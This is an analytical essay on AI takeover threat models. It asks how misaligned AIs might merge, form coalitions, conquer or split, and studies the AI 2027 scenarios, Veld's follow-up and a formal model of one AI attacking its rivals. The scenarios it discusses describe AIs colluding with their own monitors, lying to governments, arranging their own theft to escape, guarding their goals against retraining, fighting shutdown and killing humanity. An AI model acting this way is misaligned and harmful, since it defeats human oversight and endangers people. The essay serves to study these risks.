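# How the number of misaligned AI agents can change during a catastrophe: mergers, conquests, coalitions and splits

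## What it means for the number of AI agents to change

Many scenarios in research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) involve AI systems taking control of the world from people. Writers commonly sort these scenarios by whether one AI or several end up in power, but the number of AIs can change as events unfold. Suppose that two rival states each run a powerful AI, and that neither AI has the goals its makers wanted. Instead of fighting, the two AIs agree to design a third AI whose goals give weight to both of theirs, hand it their computers and weapons, and shut down. The number of AIs falls from two to one, though neither defeated the other. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, contains a deal much like this.

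The number can also change when one AI overpowers another, or when a single AI divides into several with different goals. Tracking these changes requires a rule for what counts as one AI. The rule isn't obvious, because a single AI model can run as thousands of copies at once on computers in many places.

### Agents and singletons

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. From here on, "agent" means a system or group of systems that pursues one set of goals and settles its internal conflicts by one decision procedure. Two charities that both want to end malaria are still two agents if they have no common procedure for settling disagreements about how to spend a donation. A company whose departments argue over the budget until the chief executive decides is closer to being one agent.

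The configuration is how the running systems are grouped into agents at a given time. If systems a1 and a2 act as one agent and b1 acts as another, the configuration is {a1, a2} {b1}, which contains two agents. Starting another copy of a1 leaves the number at two. If a2 adopts its own goals and stops following the procedure it shared with a1, the number rises to three.

The number of AI agents that exist can differ from the number that hold decisive power. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) proposed the term singleton for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. The agency need not be a single mind. Bostrom's examples include a dictatorship, a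 superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, and even a moral code that spreads until everyone follows it, provided that its followers can monitor and enforce compliance. He added that a singleton may contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

A treaty body can therefore be a singleton if it is strong enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) counts a set of global norms as a singleton if the norms include effective means of enforcing themselves. A body that sends inspectors but has no force to back them fails this test, because a member can expel the inspectors and rearm. A body that holds all the heavy weapons but does not control land or taxes passes the test for military matters and perhaps not for the rest. *Pause at least after unipolarity*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar arrangement, in which a worldwide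 monopoly on violence leaves countries sovereign except in military matters and in building more powerful AIs. The post calls this outcome unipolar whether the monopoly belongs to a misaligned AI, a country that won a war or a coalition that assembled peacefully.

A scenario is typically called unipolar if one AI holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that analysing a multipolar scenario requires information about how the agents interact, which analysing a singleton does not.

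A polarity label describes a whole scenario as unipolar or multipolar. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) divides the long-run future into worlds where one AI controls everything and worlds where many AIs reach a more or less stable balance. The Metaculus forecasting question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) presents the same choice as a yes or no, and at one point, with 59 forecasters, the estimate for a singleton was 33%. Such a label can describe how a scenario ends, but it doesn't fit a whole scenario in which two AIs build a joint successor, because that world is multipolar before the handover and unipolar after it.

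### Conquest, coalition, merger and split

Conquest occurs when one agent disables another or takes its resources without giving any weight to its goals. The best evidence is what the winner does afterwards. If the loser wanted forests preserved and the winner clears them once it controls the land, the loser's goals no longer have any influence. If the winner spares a tenth of the forest because the loser threatened to destroy everything before it was defeated, the two agents struck a bargain, however lopsided, and the event was not a pure conquest.

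In a coalition, agents keep separate goals and act together under an agreement. Cooperation alone is poor evidence of a coalition, because two misaligned AIs that both want to escape human oversight may each disable the same monitoring system without communicating. Better evidence is an AI making sacrifices that serve only its partner's goals, and stopping when the partner no longer gives it anything in return. Coalitions face the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could later gain by breaking it.

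A merger replaces two or more agents with one whose goals combine theirs. The new AI is a successor, meaning an AI built to replace one or more existing ones. The replacement counts as a merger if the successor's choices reflect the goals of every predecessor. If A wanted as many factories as possible and B wanted as many telescopes as possible, a merged successor should keep building both, even when no one is left to object. If it builds telescopes for a year and then only factories, that suggests A rigged the design, which would make the apparent merger a conquest by fraud.

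In a split, one agent becomes two or more with different goals. This could happen if a subagent, a system that an AI creates or directs to do part of its work, starts to pursue something other than its task. It could also happen through value drift, a gradual change in the goals on which a system acts. Disagreement is weak evidence of a split, because two copies of the same AI will give different answers when they have seen different things. A stronger test is to give both copies the same information. If they still work toward different outcomes, and neither accepts the procedure that used to settle such disputes, they have split.

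Mergers, conquests, coalitions and splits affect the number of agents and the number of top-level powers differently. Suppose agent A runs systems a1 and a2, agent B runs systems b1 and b2, and the two agents are evenly matched.

| Event | Configuration afterwards | Agents | Top-level powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disables B | {a1, a2} | 1 | 1 |
| A and B sign a treaty that either can break | {a1, a2} {b1, b2} | 2 | 2 |
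| A and B sign a comprehensive treaty that neither can break | {a1, a2} {b1, b2} | 2 | 1 |
| A and B build a successor, c, and shut down | {c} | 1 | 1 |
| a2 takes up its own goals and breaks with a1 | {a1} {a2} {b1, b2} | 3 | 3, if each can defend itself |

If agent A conquers agent B or merges with it, two agents become one. B's goals are lost in a conquest but continue to shape the world after a merger. An unbreakable treaty makes the world unipolar without reducing the number of agents.

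### Hard cases

Real cases would be messier than the table. Suppose A and B do not trust each other to honour their treaty, so they build a machine, M, that watches both and seizes the resources of whichever breaks the terms. If M chooses its own means of keeping the treaty in force, M is itself an agent, and the number of agents has gone from two to three. But if A and B can no longer leave the treaty or overpower M, and the treaty also settles who controls which territory, the arrangement has both of the abilities that define a singleton, and the number of top-level powers has fallen from two to one.

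This arrangement differs from a merger because A and B still pursue different goals on matters the treaty leaves open. After a merger, A and B would no longer exist. If the treaty grew to settle every question, M would in effect be their successor.

An AI that loses a war but keeps running under the winner's orders is also hard to count. The winner may find the loser useful because the loser knows its own factories and networks better than anyone. Keeping it does not stop the winner from being a singleton. According to LessWrong's glossary entry *Singleton*, a singleton need not micromanage its domain and could allow diverse forms of organisation inside it. The number of agents depends on whether the loser's old goals still influence its choices. If the winner has rewritten those goals, or they no longer affect any choice the loser makes, the loser has become a subagent and there is one agent.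 If the loser obeys only because it is being watched, and would pursue its old goals as soon as supervision lapsed, there are two agents in a unipolar world. The two cases can look the same from outside for years. The loser's conduct where the winner cannot see or punish it would distinguish them, but a loser waiting for its chance would try not to reveal that evidence. An observer who recorded the war as a conquest that left one agent could later mistake the loser's revolt for a split.

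Thousands of copies with one goal are usually one agent, mainly because they share the goal and less because they share an origin. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman considered emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do its work. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Bostrom generalised the idea in his 2014 book, defining a superorganism by its members' full commitment to a common goal, whether or not they descend from one original. One copy could train as an accountant and another as an electrical engineer, and the group would still be one agent.

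The rule needs care when copies have a goal such as "keep me running". The wording is the same in every copy, but "me" refers to a different copy each time, so the copies may compete for the same computers. Copies also change with experience. In a discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, another post from the reading group, one reader proposed a political system in which all the copies descended from one individual would count as a single unit, with a fixed number of votes however many members it had. Members who had become different enough could perhaps form their own unit. Another reader objected that being a copy is a matter of degree, so somebody would have to choose the point at which a member may leave. The same objection applies to the definition of an agent. The number of agents is clear when the copies accept a common way of settling their disputes or plainly reject it, but vague in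 between.

### Singletons that form late

Scenarios that begin with several powers and end with one are an old idea. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how many projects would emerge from the transition to superhuman AI. He answers that it depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, one project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts years or decades, several will probably go through it together. For lengths in between, a modest lead can be enough for one project to emerge alone. In his example, a takeoff lasts twelve months, and growth becomes explosive after the ninth, once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its nearest rival reaches the explosive stage.

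Bostrom described how, even if several powers emerge, a second technological breakthrough might later reduce their number to one. If two superintelligent powers were a few days apart in development, that lead would be very large. AIs would by then be doing the research, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than people could, so the next decisive technology might take only hours or minutes to develop. The leader might also have less to fear from attacking, because a power made of software could restore its dead from backups and would hardly be deterred by losing nine-tenths of its population.

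Bostrom himself acknowledged that the lead disappears if copying and stealing discoveries speeds up as much as making them does. A power that trails by a few days and has superintelligent advice can also foresee that the leader's next breakthrough may lead to its defeat. This gives it strong reason to attack or bargain first, so the prospect of a conquest could itself bring about a coalition or a merger.

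The other main route is a treaty. Powers that united could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, and test new AI designs without rushing. Rivals might want an agreement for these reasons, but they don't explain why a rival would keep the agreement once it would gain more by breaking it, which is the commitment problem again.

Bostrom also argued that digital organisations could grow far larger than human ones, because loyal copies do not shirk, leak secrets or play office politics. That would help a singleton to form by either route. He conceded that the same upheaval might break powers up instead, but suggested that the added uncertainty is a reason to take a singleton more seriously. That reasoning applies only to someone who would otherwise think a singleton unlikely, and Bostrom said in 2005 that he already thought one probable.

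Bostrom's account is almost entirely about many agents becoming one. In the 2005 paper, he wrote that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Whether an AI could monitor its own copies and subagents that well is an open question. If it could not, the number of agents could rise again.

The final number of agents may sometimes be all an analyst needs to know, but in other cases the order of events matters too. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a LessWrong post, calls it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world, at separate times without using it to entrench themselves. If that is right, the first group to gain such a lead is also the last, and naming the scenario after that group leaves out little. *Bootstrapping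 to Viatopia*, a Forethought essay on how societies become locked into one future, describes how leaders who can secure their power only for a short time use that time to secure it for longer, until it becomes permanent. The point of no return may then come well before anyone can hold power forever, and perhaps while several agents are still competing. Two scenarios that both end with one AI may also differ in whose goals that AI serves, and in whether there was a period of rivalry between AIs when people could still act.

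## Published takeover stories in which AIs merge or split

Two long scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, follow several AIs through secret deals, a joint successor and a joint venture that falls apart. The scenarios are fictional but written as forecasts, so they give a date and a cause for each change in the number of AIs.

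### Two AIs replaced by one

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) centres on two imaginary companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By September 2027 OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, and *AI 2027* treats its copies as one actor. Much like the superorganisms that Shulman and Bostrom described, the copies work to preserve the collective and widen its influence, though no single copy cares whether it keeps running. In October, after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has a separate ending for each result.

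In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Giving a new AI the right goals is hard for Agent-4, as it was for its own makers, but it succeeds. OpenBrain still uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5, and the two collude. Because the two models serve the same goals and work together, they count as one agent.

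DeepCent also has a misaligned AI, DeepCent-2. Early in 2028, it sees that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans, forming a coalition of two. Each AI tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both governments respond by rushing to build robot factories. People see two hostile powers, even though the AIs directing both build-ups have already agreed to cooperate.

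In 2029 the governments agree to stop the arms race. As the main term of the peace, the two AIs propose a new model called Consensus-1 that will replace them both. They have designed it as a compromise between their own goals, but the public believes it wants America and China to flourish. Under international monitoring, America replaces all the chips that ran Agent-5, and China replaces the chips that ran its own AI. Consensus-1 now has no rival. It waits so that it can gather more power, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

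This looks like a merger, but the story gives little sign of the Chinese AI's goals in what Consensus-1 does. By 2035 the surface of the Earth holds datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders, which *AI 2027* calls Agent-4's version of utopia. A note adds that the Chinese AI's goals have a place there too, and that the details were left out because they didn't seem important. The details don't affect the number of agents, but they are the main evidence for whether this was a merger or a conquest by fraud. Without them, the reader has to take the fairness of the bargain on trust. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique posted on LessWrong, doubts that the bargain would happen at all, because Agent-5 is so much the stronger party.

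### An enforcer with the same name

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4, by now half a million, had used to communicate, and leaves them to message one another in English. Researchers then question isolated copies separately, the copies contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts the model down. Locking the memory did not split Agent-4 into half a million agents, because the copies still had the same goals. But it removed much of their means of agreeing on one course of action, so it is less clear that they were still one agent in those last weeks.

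In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's superintelligent Safer-4 has, by 2028, the goals its makers intended, but the Chinese model DeepCent-2 is misaligned. That July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge, admits that it is misaligned, and asks for an offer. Safer-4 and its American partners get most of the resources in space because they are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. For a few percent more, DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with one that answers to the United States.

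The two AIs then design an enforcer, also called Consensus-1. Its highest priority is to uphold their treaty, even against later orders or retraining. Both countries fit their datacentres with chips that can run only Consensus-1. Once it runs on a large majority of each side's chips, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines.

The new AI has the same name in both endings, but the arrangements differ. A note on how such deals might work says the new AI can either carry out a compromise between the two parties' interests or be bound to obey a treaty between them. In the race ending it carries out a compromise, and the parent AIs merge into it. In the slowdown ending it is bound by a treaty, and DeepCent-2 still has its own goals and a share of space in which to pursue them. The slowdown ending matches the case of A, B and the machine M that polices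 their treaty, in which there are three agents and one top-level power.

The count of three AIs assumes that the old ones survive, but the story is inconsistent about that. The deal requires both countries to replace their old AIs along with their chips. Yet copies of Safer-4 are managing the American economy in October 2028, people can consult a later version on their phones in 2029, and in 2030 the American and Chinese superintelligences bring about a bloodless coup in China that they had planned for years. The plot makes more sense with three AIs, because if Consensus-1 had replaced the other two, it would be doing all this under several names.

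Both endings finish with Consensus-1 running on most of the world's chips, and both would count as unipolar. In one, nearly everyone is dead, while in the other, people are settling the solar system under a world government that the United States controls, and a misaligned AI owns a minority of the universe.

### A merger that lasts less than a month

*AI 2027 Response* also criticized the scenario for portraying a mainly two-sided world, although several other American companies would probably remain important. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has a more crowded race. Steven Veld, who wrote it as a fellow of the research training programme MATS, gives OpenBrain two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, each only a month behind. He also has Agent-4 fight its shutdown, whereas in the 2025 scenario it submitted.

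Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and DeepCent retrains them into its own model, Deep-1. OpenBrain meanwhile develops Agent-2 into Agent-3 and then Agent-4. Deep-1 and Agent-4, whose dealings drive the plot, therefore both descend from Agent-2, but they diverged because two groups of people trained it in different directions. Their shared origin doesn't make them trust each other, and Deep-1 treats Agent-4 as a possible threat when they later meet.

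Agent-4 and Deep-1 meet because Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its aims and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent gives the copy to Deep-1 to study. In early October the two AIs form an entity made of hundreds of thousands of instances of both, spread through DeepCent's whole operation. Veld's scenario compares this to a "corporate merger". The arrangement is meant to keep either AI from betraying the other. Agent-4 supplies research insights, and Deep-1 quickly becomes much more capable.

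The joint entity ends within the month. The American government concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. DeepCent fears sabotage, and its own model, renamed Deep-2, is nearly as good by then, so it freezes its copies of Agent-4. Agent-4 has already sent copies of itself to computers elsewhere. In November it publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and over a dozen accept.

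Those governments include India and Pakistan, so copies of Agent-4 now advise rival states, but the scenario still treats Agent-4 as a single actor. That is accurate only if every copy keeps the same goals whatever its hosts do to it. Veld assumes that Agent-4 can ensure this because it has perfected the protection of its goals against retraining. If the protection failed in a few countries, the number of agents would rise, and Agent-4 might be bargaining on behalf of copies that no longer shared its goals.

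In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States declines to escalate, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so the two AIs approach Elara-3. Elara-3 is the Elaris model and is aligned with its makers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer to leave Earth alone in return for a share of everything else. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice Agent-4's share because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

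Agent-4 and Deep-2 haggled over separate shares in December, which they would have had no reason to do if they had truly merged in October. Veld's commentary explains that the best policy for each was to cooperate while that benefited it and to defect as soon as it could seize power alone, and that they stayed together because neither could. His diagrams also show them as separate allies. In the LessWrong version of the scenario, a dashed line between them indicates that they are working together.

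The October event is a coalition with unusually close ties, though the plot can also be read as a merger followed by a split. That reading would need a common procedure for settling the joint entity's internal conflicts, and the scenario describes none. Instances of the two AIs work side by side, and each AI can hurt the other. The coalition ends, as coalitions can, without either side's goals having changed.

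The three AIs then design Consensus-1, which will publicly enforce an arms control treaty and secretly enforce the division of space. Making enough chips that run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until then, governments rely on cruder methods, starting by switching off roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay ready to attack if the treaty fails. So for most of 2028 the world has three agents under a treaty that could still collapse, and gains a single top-level power only as Consensus-1 takes over the chips.

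### Counting agents and counting companies

The table counts AIs that lead their side or pursue goals of their own, and treats all copies of a model as one agent.

| Story and date | What the AIs do | AI agents | What happens to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending, early 2028 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 form a coalition | 2 | OpenBrain and DeepCent stay separate |
| Race ending, 2029 to 2030 | Consensus-1 replaces both, then kills humanity | 1 | No merger |
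| Slowdown ending, July 2028 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 make a deal | 2 | OpenBrain already has most of the computing power of five US rivals |
| Slowdown ending, after the chip replacement | Consensus-1 enforces the deal | 3 | No further change |
| Veld, September 2027 | Agent-4, Deep-1, Elara-3 and Neuro-3 compete | 4 | Four leading companies |
| Veld, October 2027 | Agent-4 and Deep-1 form a coalition | 3 | Elaris absorbs NeuroMorph, leaving three |
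| Veld, November to December 2027 | Agent-4 spreads, then three AIs divide space | 3 | Elaris takes most of OpenBrain's computing power, leaving two |
| Veld, end of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips | 4 | No further change |

Companies consolidate in both scenarios, but the number of companies is a poor guide to the number of AIs. Veld's scenario has two American takeovers. In the first, NeuroMorph joins Elaris. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40% of the combined company and its chief executive becomes the company's president, but its AI, Neuro-3, drops out because the companies choose Elara-3 as their only flagship model. A month later, the President uses emergency powers to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. This finishes OpenBrain as a competitor, but its AI, Agent-4, has already escaped and later becomes one of the three parties that divide the universe.

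The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a larger consolidation in November 2027, when the President uses the same powers to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, and the companies' executives get seats on the committee that oversees the project. The members still have different goals. Some fantasise about taking over the world, and the committee makes each member's conversations with the AI visible to all the others so that nobody can get its help in plotting. China began consolidating earlier, merging its best researchers into a group led by DeepCent from 2026.

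Company mergers affect the AIs indirectly. They leave fewer American models at the frontier, and the computing power transferred in a merger decides which model improves fastest. Elara-3 can overtake Agent-4 and Deep-2 largely because Elaris gets OpenBrain's computers, and fear of being overtaken leads the other two AIs to negotiate.

### How much the plots prove

Neither story's authors claim that events will go as they describe. *AI 2027*'s authors wrote it one period at a time and rewrote it repeatedly, drawing on comments from more than 100 readers and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles. They wrote the race ending first, and it reflects what seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful route from the same starting point, and they call its alignment assumptions optimistic. At the committee's vote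 in October 2027, they warn that they are now guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and that they are "not particularly attached" to this scenario. Every merger and deal between AIs in *AI 2027* comes after that warning.

Veld says that his scenario depicts what he thinks is most likely, and that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, broadly agree that its events are at least plausible. In his own comments, Kokotajlo says the run of upheavals followed by a grand treaty feels a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, and he can imagine the United States racing on and winning everything, or a world war. He still takes the sequence seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The exercises provide some evidence, though it is evidence about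 what human players think an AI would do.

Readers pressed hardest on the October merger. One asked why Agent-4, which was much smarter than Deep-1, would not seize control once it made up a large part of the joint entity. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Veld replied that DeepCent's staff trusted Deep-1 more than a stolen American model, so Deep-1 could probably have had Agent-4 shut down. He added that Deep-1 was almost certain to lose to the better-equipped Americans if it did nothing, and that Agent-4 could refuse to help unless it got full cooperation. But he conceded that a slower, more cautious merger would have been more rational, and he wasn't sure how the game theory would play out. He had made the merger abrupt partly for brevity, and it is the one part of the scenario he would expand.

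Consensus-1 has a similar weakness as evidence. All three stories end with it, but they are not independent, so they give much less reason to think that rival AIs tend to arrive at it than three independent stories would. Veld was surprised at how close his ending came to the slowdown ending. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and both ran into problems. He could not tell whether this reflected something real or only a lack of imagination, since, as he put it, "I stole the Consensus-1 idea from AI 2027". He also thought it plausible that the treaty would fail and a world war follow, and he wrote the version where it holds largely because that was easier to model.

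The idea of rival machines merging is also much older than either scenario. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, an American computer that controls the country's nuclear weapons discovers a Soviet counterpart, and the two merge. As in the race ending, two systems built by opposing superpowers become a single ruler. But the machines in *Colossus* join directly, without designing a successor, and their governments know about it and are alarmed. In *AI 2027*, people celebrate the merger because they think it is a peace treaty. Since a novelist thought of this plot during the Cold War, it may come easily to forecasters today for reasons that have little to do with how AIs would behave.

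A detailed story can show that a sequence of events is possible, if each party at each step has a reason to do what it does, given what it knows. Nobody can then dismiss a change from two AIs to one, or from three agents to four, as a confusion. Writing the steps out also exposes the weak ones, as the questions about Deep-1 did. *AI 2027* gives this as a reason for writing scenarios, since working out a full picture reveals questions that had been missed.

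Each detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely. If Veld's ending needs six things to happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 26%. The end state can still be more likely than that, because other paths lead to it. For instance, Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 could have divided space without the October merger.

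Kokotajlo's general outlook does not depend on a particular number of AIs either. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with him, describes a future in which "just a handful" of superintelligent systems control everything. In his team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, governments make the decisive agreement before any AI can make one for them. Rodriguez and Cox report that the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

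None of the AI Futures Project's plots follows a war between AIs to its end. In both endings of *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario, the strongest AIs weigh the cost of fighting and choose to bargain, even when one side expects it would probably win. Kokotajlo has remarked that the United States might have raced on and won everything, but the group did not write that story, in which the leading AI uses its advantage and leaves the others with nothing.

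## One AI defeating its rivals

An AI that wanted to leave its rivals with nothing would have to strike before they could protect themselves. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this race in *The Polarity Problem*, which they wrote in 2023 on a Center for AI Safety philosophy fellowship. The paper still seems to be a draft. The Center's *Simon Goldstein* page lists a journal for another paper by the pair but not for this one, though the page may be out of date.

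### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

The model has two AIs, a leader and a laggard, and four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AI needs, once it exists, to start pursuing its own goals and become able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the laggard's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
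- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no finished defence. Suppose takeoff takes 90 days, the laggard starts it 20 days after the leader, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 15. The leader can attack on day 120, but the laggard's defence is not ready until day 125, five days too late. With a lag of only 10 days, the defence would be ready on day 115 and both AIs would survive.

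In general, the leader attacks at time TT + AT, and the laggard finishes its defence at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if TT + AT < LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels, leaving:

AT < LT + DT

A laggard that can prepare a defence exactly as fast as the leader can prepare an attack therefore still loses, because it started later.

Takeoff time cancels only if it is the same for both AIs. If the laggard learns from the leader's work and completes its takeoff 10 days faster, the effect is the same as shortening the lag by 10 days. The result also contradicts Bostrom's argument that a takeoff that speeds up towards the end widens the leader's advantage. The size of the advantage makes no difference in this model, because the outcome depends only on whether an attack arrives before the defence is ready. Faster growth could still matter indirectly by shortening attack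 time.

### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, since either one alone is then enough to satisfy the inequality. In their example, someone expects a lag of months, attacks and defences that take days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

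| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The four cases in which the leader is certain to win have a total probability of 0.92, which is the lowest probability of a unipolar outcome consistent with these beliefs. When the attack takes longer than either the lag or the defence, the leader wins only if the lag and the defence together take longer than the attack. A 10-day attack succeeds against a 7-day lag plus a 5-day defence, but fails against a 4-day lag plus a 3-day defence. Almost all of the 0.92 comes from cases where the lag is longer than the attack, which have a probability of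 0.91.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also try bell-shaped (normal) distributions for the three durations, each with a mean and a standard deviation (SD) that measures its spread. The leader wins when LT + DT − AT is above zero. If the durations vary independently, this total is also normally distributed, so the leader's probability of winning is easy to calculate.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | LT + DT − AT | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
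|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 60, SD 3 | Mean 6, SD 1 | Mean 3, SD 1 | Mean 57, SD 3.3 | About 1 |
| Mean 15, SD 3 | Mean 30, SD 3 | Mean 3, SD 1 | Mean −12, SD 4.4 | About 0.003 |

The probability of conquest is very sensitive to the lag. With the attack and defence times in the lower row, it rises from 0.003 at an average lag of 15 to 0.5 at 27 and 0.98 at 36. If the units are days, an analyst who knows only that the laggard is between two and five weeks behind can't tell whether conquest is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

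### Whether attacks are faster than defences

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that both the defence and the lag will probably take longer than an attack. Their argument about defence comes from computer security. If a system has 100 hidden flaws and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker uses. A defender with enough resources to find and fix all 100 is safe however much the attacker spends. So attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it when they invest a lot.

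More recent work gives less reason to assume that attackers have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if it kept the defender's services running, the agents' success rates at defending and at breaking in did not differ significantly. The two sides may have been about equal, or there may have been too few contests to detect a difference.

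*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a cyber arms race in which more investment can hurt the defender's position. The model compares the harm done by an extra unit of attacking AI with the protection gained from an extra unit of defensive AI. Defence may start out ahead, but the attacker's AI can also wear down the protection that the defender's AI provides, and it has more to wear down as that protection grows. The defender's early advantage can therefore shrink as its own spending grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, sometimes shifting the balance unpredictably.

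This evidence concerns break-ins at ordinary computer systems. Disabling a rival AI for good is harder because the attacker must also deal with its backups and the people who could restart it. Such an attack therefore takes longer than the security literature alone would suggest.

The lag depends partly on how many projects are competing, because with more projects the leader's nearest rival is likely to be closer behind. Sudden, unpredictable jumps in ability would lengthen the lag. With a lag of one month, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, an attack would need to take less than a month plus the time a rival needs for its defence.

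### What the model assumes

The simple model makes eight assumptions:

1. The leader never defends and the laggard never attacks.
2. Each AI acts as soon as it can, without weighing the costs.
3. Each AI knows which of them is ahead.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against an AI without a finished defence and always fails against an AI with one.
6. There is only one round.
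7. Neither AI knows what the other has decided to do.
8. The AIs cannot avoid a fight by striking a bargain.

The draft's later sections relax the first four. When the AIs weigh the downsides of attacking, the leader attacks only if the expected value of attacking is higher than that of leaving its rival alone. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader, peace 40 and a failed attack 20. The leader attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 25%. If a failed attack would start a ruinous war worth −200, the chance must be above 80%. If a failed attack would leave the leader no worse off than peace, any chance of victory is enough.

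The laggard's choice is easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that defending takes few resources and that defeat is a disaster, so the laggard defends whenever it has some chance of finishing its defence in time. They conclude that leaders will usually attack and laggards will usually defend, unless failed attacks carry a heavy penalty such as retaliation or lost trade.

Letting either AI attack changes little. The laggard can win only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time (LT + AT < DT). A laggard that prepares an attack while it has no defence also risks losing everything if the leader strikes first. The leader has less reason to defend than to attack, because a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence.

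Uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. Suppose attacks take two months, defences take one, and one AI is six months behind the other. The leader's attack succeeds, but the laggard's fails. An AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of being the leader therefore has a 50% chance of failing if it attacks, by its own estimate, and may itself be attacked. This gives both AIs a reason to defend.

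With more than two AIs, an attacker has to beat every rival's defence to be the only one left. If it had an independent 0.92 chance against each of four rivals, its chance of beating all four would be about 0.72. The true figure could be higher if the rivals run similar software and one attack works on all of them, or lower if the attacker has to split its resources between several attacks. A leader could also win only in part, reducing five AIs to three, which the simple model doesn't cover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention such partial victories in a footnote and leave them for later work.

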